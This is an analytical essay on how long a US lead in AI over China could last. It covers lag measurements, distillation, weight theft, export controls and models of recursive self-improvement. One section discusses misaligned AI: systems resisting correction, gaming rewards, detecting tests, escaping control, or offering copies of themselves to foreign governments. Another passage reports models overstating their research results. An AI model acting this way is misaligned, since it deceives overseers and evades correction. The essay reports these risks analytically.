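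| European armies over non-industrial states, from about 1840 | About a century | The gap in industry and limits on arms sales | Most lost their independence, Ethiopia bought arms and Japan industrialised |

The cost of copying partly explains why some leads lasted and others eroded, but that cost can change. Nuclear weapons and guided weapons both became cheaper to make as knowledge and components spread, while stealth fighters did not. Forecasting whether an AI lead would last therefore requires estimating how fast the cost of matching a given model falls, and recent evidence on copying AI models can provide that estimate.

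Leads also tend to erode faster when rivals can see how the technology works. Any naval attaché could count *Dreadnought*'s guns, and engineers could learn much of what they needed from the ship's layout. A photograph of an F-22 reveals its shape but not its software or the chemistry of its coating. AI is in between, since a developer can hide its training methods but has to let customers see what the model does.

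In several of these cases, how long the lead lasted depended on whether rivals had the industry to copy the technology. The Soviet Union learned from spies how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Germany in 1906 already had almost everything it needed to build battleships like Britain's HMS Dreadnought. For AI, the corresponding industry is advanced chip manufacturing. A country without enough advanced chips can know exactly how a model works and still be unable to train one.

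Whether a lead lasted depended most on the size of the gap at first contact and how much time the leader left its rivals to catch up. In 1898, Sudan had no factories that could make a machine gun and no time left to build any. Japan was almost as far behind in 1853 but had half a century to catch up.

### How far to trust such a list

People remember technological leads that had dramatic results, so any list of famous cases leaves out many that mattered little. Germany led the world in rigid airships for most of the First World War and gained almost nothing from it. Short leads between close rivals are also forgotten. France launched the first ocean-going armoured warship, *Gloire*, in November 1859, and Britain launched a larger one, *Warrior*, 13 months later.

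Some of the long leads have not ended, so the figures for carriers and stealth aircraft are minimums. Nobody knows whether the American advantage in stealth will last another five years or another thirty. Readers can cite the F-22 to argue that an AI lead would last, or *Dreadnought* to argue that it would vanish, but they would be choosing the example that fits what they already expect.

A broader sample gives some protection against this. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers the spread of 15 technologies through 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer ones faster. That average includes many poor countries that were never competing with the inventor, so it is a much better guide to how long most of the world might trail in AI than to how long the second-placed state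 would.

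## How an AI lead erodes

China trails the United States in AI by months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. By comparison, Germany took 34 months to answer *Dreadnought*, and China took 34 years to field a stealth fighter after the United States did.

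### The size of the lead in late 2026

Most other measurements concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gap between them is also a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

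*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a public closed model first scored as well as each open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month before. This lag grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases its next model, so a single reading can be off by a month or more.

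Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests, eight with private questions and nine with public ones.

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
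| Open-weight models behind closed ones, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| The same, by length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| The same, on tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| The same, on tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind the closed frontier, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
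| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on the same day | 177 days | Raschka |

The gap between public and private test results is a reason to doubt the shorter figures. Developers can train a model on public test questions, sometimes by accident, which makes the model look better than it is on unfamiliar work. The indices also disagree about individual models. Raschka puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, 95 days behind, but it was 133 days behind based on Epoch AI's published scores.

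Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, found that the gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). The best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. But a small percentage gap can represent months of progress. Epoch's gap between open and closed models is 8 points, about 5 percent of the leading score, which is as wide as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A Chinese lag of four to nine months fits more of the evidence than parity does.

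Open models caught up increasingly quickly until about 2025. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, found that they took 16 months, until July 2024, to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only seven months to match GPT-4o. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models had fallen to three months by late 2025 but has since risen to four.

The gap in ability between open and closed models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months, so the leading closed model can do tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. If that length doubled every three months, the same lag would let the closed model do tasks 2.8 times as long.

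### Who is ahead inside the United States

The American lead is steadier than any single American company's. In Epoch's list of record-setting models, first place changed hands five times between September 2024 and June 2026. Google took it from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and lost it 16 days later. It regained first place that November and held it for 23 days. Anthropic took first place in June 2026 by less than one point, well within the index's margin of error. Bostrom's leading project has months before rivals catch up, but the leading companies of 2024 to 2026 often had only weeks.

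These rankings cover only models that customers can use. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the company's unreleased models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the details in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. An internal model from September scored 181.8, and one from November scored 186.3. The November model is 6.9 points ahead of the public one, more than the 4.7 points between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

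OpenAI has an unreleased model stronger than its public ones, so a foreign government that judges the American lead by public models will underestimate it, unless Chinese companies' unreleased models are as far ahead of their public ones.

### How the follower catches up

Ideas spread fastest through published research. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. Rivals abroad can read a paper the day it appears, but they still need months to repeat the experiments and adapt the method to their own systems. Leading companies now publish much less about how they train their models.

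Employees who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers leave out, including which experiments failed. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Knowledge also reaches China this way. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. Some of the Chinese-trained researchers who work in America later go home. Each employee knows only part of how a model was made. Gilli and Gilli found the same limit with fighter engineers, but AI teams are much smaller than the F-35's 6,000 engineers.

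An open-weight release gives others a finished model within hours but does not teach them to build the next one. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, these releases do more to narrow the gap between the leaders and everyone else than to help China catch the United States. They also depend on companies' willingness to share their models. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models but only sells access to Qwen3-Max. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

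In distillation, a follower sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed how well this works when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1 model, to teach much smaller models to reason. A company can begin as soon as a rival puts a model on sale. Developers slow this by hiding the model's reasoning, closing suspicious accounts and limiting bulk use. They cannot stop it entirely without refusing customers, since the answers are what they sell. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models.

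tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, single out distillation because they think it plausibly adds a lot to Chinese models and is comparatively easy to curb. They separate what China develops with its own chips, staff and data from what it draws from the United States, which also includes smuggled chips, purchased training material and espionage. A follower that relies on the second source can stay close to the leader, but it would slow down if the leader stopped selling its best models. Distillation can shorten a lead without ending it.

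Theft of a model's weights would transfer the most at once, because the thief gets the result of all the computing that went into training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Chinese hackers took about 25 times as much data from the Pentagon. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Companies guard their best models far more closely than that, and a thief still needs enough chips to run what it steals. A state that steals the best model but cannot improve it will also fall behind again when the owner's next one is ready.

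Stolen methods are harder to use but stay useful for longer. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing files on Google's AI chips and data centres while he worked with Chinese start-ups.

Rivals can also find an idea for themselves. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 model showed that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, could make a model much better at long chains of reasoning. OpenAI did not explain how, but Google and DeepSeek had reasoning models within about four months. They knew where to search because they knew the approach worked, much as Soviet physicists knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible. Outsiders can seldom tell such rediscovery from a leak. China has many companies searching for these ideas. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American frontier companies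 with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. But the Chinese companies divide a smaller supply of chips.

The last way to catch up is to buy more computing power. This is slow, because a large data centre takes a year or more to build and needs a large power supply. The leader also keeps spending in the meantime. According to Caixin Global (2026), the latest Stanford report put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, more than two and a half times Segal's figure for 2024.

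### Ideas and hardware

Ideas spread more easily than hardware because one person can carry an idea away while the owner keeps using it. But a follower has to buy, power and cool every chip it uses. How fast a lead erodes therefore depends on how much of it comes from ideas and how much from hardware.

Kaplan argues that better algorithms account for most of the recent gains in capability. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the amount. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. Ho and colleagues, outside researchers, estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a result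 needs about a sixth as much computing a year later.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, which uses huge amounts of ordinary writing, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning in the second stage. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored only 137.

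With efficiency growing sixfold a year, a follower with a fifth of the leader's computing power, which is China's position by Segal's figures, could match the leader's present model in about 11 months if it learned every new method immediately. If each method reached it six months late, it would need 17 months. If both sides also tripled their computing power every year, a follower that learned methods immediately would need less than seven months.

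China's measured lag of about seven months is at the bottom of this range. The calculation is crude, because a country's share of the world's chips is not the same as the size of its largest training run. But it suggests that methods reach Chinese companies very quickly, or that distillation gives them more than methods.

Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to test ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning. A company with five times the chips can try more ideas and will probably find more that work. If so, a lead in hardware keeps producing a lead in ideas, even if each idea leaks within months.

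Secrecy could make ideas a more lasting advantage than data centres. A rival with money can see a data centre and build its own, but it cannot copy a method it has never heard of. Companies already act as if secrecy matters. When the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers" (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

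A company that keeps its best model private prevents rivals from distilling it and can still use the model for its own research. Some gains also do not spread through published papers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback, which a company with few users lacks.

A company that keeps its best model private, however, earns nothing from it directly, and it needs revenue to pay for chips. Secrets are also hard to keep when employees can leave for a competitor at short notice. The five changes of leader in 21 months suggest that American companies had not kept theirs for long up to mid-2026.

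### What export controls have done

To protect its lead in hardware, the United States barred companies in October 2022 from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The chip company Nvidia then designed the H800 to fall just within the limits. Washington banned the H800 in October 2023, but DeepSeek had already obtained enough of them to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. In 2025 the government first blocked and then allowed sales of another less powerful chip, the H20.

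Chinese developers seem to work with much less computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about 11 times as many. How much of this gap is due to the controls is less clear, since American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway.

Export controls have not kept China far behind. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, against GPT-5's 150. General efficiency gains of sixfold a year would explain a factor of about 2.3 over that time, far short of the 11-fold gap in estimated training compute. Distillation, clever engineering or a wrong estimate must explain the rest, and Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

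The effect of export controls may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind, two months more than the average since 2023. Chip limits should also hurt more when a country wants to run many copies of a model, because a follower can learn a rival's methods through distillation but still needs data centres.

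The export controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which is a clear case of internal balancing. If China succeeds, the United States will have lost sales and only delayed China's progress.

### When catching up is easy and when it is hard

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman built a framework for American strategy around this uncertainty in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Sullivan was the US national security adviser when the chip controls began, and Feldman built AI systems for the government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a time, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs easily, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds.

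In their scheme, catching up is easy if rivals can get what they need by spying, stealing weights, distilling or training cleverly on older chips. It is hard if frontier ability depends on hardware, unusual data, experienced staff and institutions that a rival cannot reproduce quickly. Suppose superintelligence is possible and China is not racing. If catching up is hard, the United States is alone at the top, which they call a unipolar moment. If it is easy, the United States gets only a "fleeting unipolar window", which it could use to stop others from reaching the same level or to strengthen its own and its allies' defences before rivals catch up. Even if catching up is hard, they expect China to start racing almost overnight once the United States succeeded.

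Export controls help the leading state most where catching up is hard. They would be nearly useless if China had good chips of its own, but they would still delay China if it relied on theft or distillation to catch up.

Sullivan and Feldman allow for cases between a world where catching up is easy and one where it is hard, and 2026 probably falls between them. Copying a model's abilities takes a few months, but matching American computing power would take years, so China can stay close behind in the quality of its best model while running far fewer copies of it. Chinese companies are also trying hard to keep up, so a window of American advantage that depends on China not competing is less likely than it sounds. Sullivan and Feldman leave open whether such a window would be long enough to block anyone.

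### From a model to an army or an economy

A state gains power from AI only when its soldiers, factories and ministries use it. Reorganising them and building weapons both take longer than copying a model.

Air combat shows how long it can take to turn an AI advance into a usable weapon. In August 2020, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights of a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency. Three years later, in September 2023, an AI system first flew a real fighter against a crewed F-16, but the aircraft was still experimental and carried safety pilots.

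Software that needs no new equipment reaches users much faster. In April 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video, and analysts in the Middle East were using it by the end of that year. A tool that finds flaws in computer systems could go into use on the day it works. The delay before use is therefore shortest for cyber operations, where a lead of a few months could matter most.

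Suppose the leader has a model seven months before its rival but takes 36 months to turn it into a working weapon. A rival that takes 24 months would have the weapon five months before the leader. A state's lead in fielded weapons is its lead in models plus the rival's delay minus its own.

Sullivan and Feldman make an argument about trade that is close to Ding's about industrial leadership. They warn that cheap, well-integrated Chinese systems could win large markets without being the best, and that Beijing may prefer to spread existing AI while others pay to develop more advanced systems. American companies might then have the best models while much of the world used Chinese ones.

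## What changes when the leading asset can improve itself

An AI model can write code, choose experiments and check results for the people building its successor. Atomic bombs did not help American physicists think faster. Industrial leads did reinforce themselves a little, because good machine tools make better machine tools, but that cycle took decades, while in AI it could take months.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Researchers now call the general process recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for everything from AI giving human researchers a little help to AI doing all their work.

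### One turn of the loop

After a company trains a model, it can run it on the same chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that the computing power needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. If the model is good enough, the copies can work as researchers. They propose changes to the training method, write the code and test the changes on small models. Many changes fail, but a few work, for example by reaching the same result with less computing, and the company uses those to train the next model. The new model is a better researcher, or it needs less computing to run, so the same chips can run more copies. Either way, the next round starts with more research labour.

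Each round is also harder than the last, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson compare the two effects in a toy model in which AI researchers write papers. The model starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in six weeks, and if that pattern continues, each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Those times add up to eight months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite, though in reality some limit would intervene first.

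Eth and Davidson express the balance as a single number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. They count software as doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research. If r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled, so progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

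Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. That factor is 1.35 when r = 0.7 and 0.63 when r = 3. If the first doubling takes a month, five doublings (a 32-fold improvement) take about ten months when r = 0.7 and about ten weeks when r = 3. So self-improvement can be fast for a while even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

### Is r above 1?

Eth and Davidson start from estimates by Epoch AI, which compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The ratio of the two, r, was 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

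They then raise their best guess to between 1 and 4, because efficiency data leave out new abilities and improvements that developers add after training. But all the data come from years when researchers had more computing power every year, which probably caused some of the progress. If computing power stays fixed, they lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 and put the chance of an explosion at 30 to 60 percent. In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and a co-author guess that such an explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of squeezing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of squeezing in more than ten.

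The final range has 1 in the middle, and the adjustments that produced it are larger than the distance from 1 to either end. So the estimates make an explosion a serious possibility but cannot show that it is the likely outcome.

### What could slow the loop

Experiments need chips, so a million AI researchers sharing the same data centre would spend much of their time waiting to use it. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need, and that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

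Training the largest models also often takes months. If the first training run after full automation takes two months and each run is 10 percent shorter than the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months, or into eight months if each is 25 percent shorter. Ord doubts that the shortening could go on for long. He calls the time each turn of the loop takes its generation time, and proves that if this cannot fall below some minimum, capability can still grow extremely fast but cannot become infinite at a fixed date, however much each turn adds. He thinks a plausible course is a period of acceleration as AI replaces human researchers, then fast but steady exponential growth, then a plateau.

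A cycle of improvement takes much longer in some parts of AI development than in others. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds. Better methods for the first stage of training take months. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that chip factories use to print the finest circuits, could take decades. Ord expects the fastest cycles to run out of improvements soon, because they change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

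Much of what a state wants from AI also lies outside the self-improvement loop. A model can test a new training method on a computer, but engineers still have to run a new jet engine on a test stand and test-fire a new missile. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. The leader's software could improve 30-fold before its new weapons had their first trials.

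### From months behind to times behind

As with open and closed models, a constant lag in months can mean a growing gap in ability. For a follower that repeats everything the leader does, the size of the gap is:

gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

| Capability doubles every | Gap at a 3-month lag | Gap at a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
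| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

A follower six months behind is nearly level with the leader if capability doubles every year, but the same delay leaves it far less capable if capability doubles every month. Ord similarly warns that self-improvement would widen the leader's gap over a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. This is the best argument for expecting a lead in AI to behave differently from the lead in battleships.

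But the gap shrinks again if progress slows. Suppose, in the two examples above, that the first doubling takes one month and a follower with equal chips reaches full automation 180 days after the leader. With r = 0.7, the leader is about 14 times ahead on the day the follower starts its own loop, but only about 2.4 times ahead 300 days later. With r = 3, the leader would hit whatever limit exists in less than three months, and the follower would reach it about six months after the leader, so the leader would have only a few months to use its enormous advantage.

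This assumes that the lag stays constant. A leader with more chips might lengthen it, while leaks and copying would shorten it.

### Why the gap in power may be smaller

A model that is 64 times better by Eth and Davidson's measure does 64 times as much research on the same chips, but it does not give its owner 64 times as many ships. If a state's power rose with the fourth root of its AI capability, because people, factories and raw materials also mattered, a 64-fold lead would make it 2.8 times as powerful. If power rose with the tenth root, the state would be 1.5 times as powerful. Nobody knows the exponent, and it surely differs between cyber operations and tank warfare.

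Some tasks also have a ceiling on performance. A competent player can always force a draw at noughts and crosses, even against a superintelligence. A program contains a finite number of security flaws, so once a defender's slower AI has fixed them all, a better AI has none left to exploit. Ord adds that the best possible player can still lose a game that starts from a bad enough position.

Thresholds can also make a modest lead decisive. If breaking into a well-defended network takes a certain level of skill, a model just above that level succeeds where one just below it fails. An AI lead could therefore matter little in one kind of conflict and a great deal in another.

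### Evidence on whether the loop is running

The fullest public evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the METR staff were confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. They tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of it, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

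The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

Followers do not seem to have fallen further behind either. Suppose Anthropic's pace doubled in October 2025 while the developers of open-weight models, then about three months behind, kept their old pace. By December 2026 they would have been about eight months behind, but on Raschka's measure the best of them was still about three months behind. Either they sped up too, by using AI themselves or by copying, or the factor of two overstates how much the frontier as a whole sped up.

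Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. On 29 November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements do not strictly conflict, because AI could have helped Google release models more often without increasing its total progress each year. The October report is better evidence because it drew on an internal index that had risen at a steady rate.

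Direct tests of AI as a researcher have also given mixed results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

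The models seem strong at choosing the next experiment and weak at coming up with new ideas. METR's update of 20 November fits this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, China's average lag of seven months means American models can do tasks almost four times as long as Chinese models can. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds the measured acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Ord thinks even unlimited computing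 power might not help current methods much in fields without such checks.

Forecasters disagree widely about what this record implies. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Its members put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated the question in November 2026, gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so its forecast shares the uncertainties of METR's work and does not independently confirm it.

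### The case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that self-improving AI would lead to rapid, sustained growth in capability. He argues that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks. If AI made nine-tenths of research work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. Physical limits would eventually stop growth. And large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance, as in chess, where exponentially more computing has raised ratings at a roughly constant rate.

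The chip example is weaker evidence against accelerating progress than it looks. Research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. That makes r, the number of output doublings per doubling of research effort, about 5, close to the 5 to 7 that Eth and Davidson report for computing hardware. Although ideas got much harder to find, progress would still have sped up if the research workforce had doubled each time chip density did.

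In the chess example, progress looks steady or exponential depending on the scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in ratings is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Neither scale is the correct one. The balance of power depends on which tasks the better system can do that the weaker one cannot.

Thorstad's bottleneck argument is harder to rebut. Eth and Davidson reply that human researchers would move to the tasks AI could not do, but this helps only until so few of those tasks are left that adding people no longer speeds them up. AI has done poorly at designing useful evaluations, which suggests that some research tasks are still hard to automate, though models have been improving at this one.

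### A lead that its owner may not control

None of the weapons in the earlier cases could disobey. The nearest precedent is the Mamluks, enslaved soldiers whom the sultans of Egypt bought, trained and relied on because they fought so well. In 1250 the Mamluks took the throne.

Rendall and colleagues describe a similar danger. A state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could replace anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but an AI that escaped human control might end up at the top of that hierarchy itself. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without the risk of being switched off, so a system with slightly wrong goals would have reason to resist correction even if it hated no one. They point out that some existing systems already knowingly break rules to get reward, and that leading models can often tell when somebody is testing them. They also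 quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that a system in trouble could offer copies of itself to foreign governments that have little to lose, which would end the leader's advantage.

Self-improvement makes this harder to prevent. Ord warns that it would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, and that one misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors. The people in charge would have less time to examine each model before it helped build the next.

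The danger still lies mostly in the future. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two replies from proponents of racing, though they reject the proponents' conclusion. The first is that safety researchers may need advanced models to study, so slowing down would delay their work too. The second is that the models may help with that work. Both points have some force, but they justify building capable models more than rushing to build them.

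Caution also shrinks the lead. If capability doubles every month and a leader six months ahead stops for two months to check its systems, its advantage over its nearest rival falls from 64-fold to 16-fold. A leader afraid of losing its lead will be tempted to skip the check, most of all when self-improvement is fastest, which is also when a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

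## A model of when an early lead widens or closes

Self-improvement widens a lead, while copying by rivals narrows it. Whether the lead grows depends on the relative strength of these effects, how widely each side uses its AI, and what it earns from it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, combines these factors in one mathematical model. The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs, and AGI that can do any job a person can. Sytsma gives the leader a head start of three months to two years, which then fades, and calculates whether the follower catches up within 20 years.

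A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself, so that the follower's income keeps falling further behind. Sytsma does not claim that such a leader could force others to obey it.

### Three gaps

Sytsma divides the leader's advantage into three gaps. The technology gap, Δx, is how much better its AI and methods are. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more widely its economy uses AI. The hardware gap, Δh, is how much more capacity it has to run AI. Each gap is a difference between logarithms, so 0 means the two sides are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, 2.3 means ten times as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

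Each gap changes every year as follows:

- change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·(the smaller of Δz and Δh)
- change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·(Δz − Δh), with the last term only when Δz exceeds Δh
- change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start. The most important other term is λx, the effect of the technology gap on itself. If λx is negative, the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away, and a value of −0.14 closes half the gap in about five years. If it is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. The leader also learns by using AI, at a rate β, because a model used in thousands of hospitals and factories produces data that its makers can use to improve it.

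In the second equation, better technology leads to wider use at a rate ρ, and λz measures how fast the follower catches up in use. The τ term holds back a leader that wants to run more AI than its chips allow. In the third equation, μ measures how much the leader's higher income adds to its chips and data centres, and λh measures how fast the follower builds its own.

If investment responds quickly, the income gap Δy equals Δx + Δz, so a leader with twice the technology and three times the deployment is six times as rich. If investment responds slowly, the income gap opens later, but a lead can still widen when hardware is plentiful.

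| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of research knowledge; estimates of an intelligence explosion |
| β | Learning from use | 0 to 1 | No data |
| ρ | Wider use because of better technology | 0 to 1 | No data |
| λz | Closing of the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
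| λh | Closing of the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| μ | Hardware bought with extra income | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of national output |
| τ | Strength of hardware limits | 0.1 to 0.9 | No data |

### When a lead feeds on itself

Once the head start has faded, only the feedback terms matter. Suppose first that the leader has all the hardware it needs. A deployment gap of 1 adds β to the technology gap each year, while copying removes a fraction of that gap, so the technology gap settles at β divided by the size of λx. This technology gap then supports a new deployment gap, which is larger by ρ and smaller by the size of λz. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies the original lead by βρ / (λx·λz). The lead dies away if the result is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so the condition for a widening lead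 is

βρ > λx·λz.

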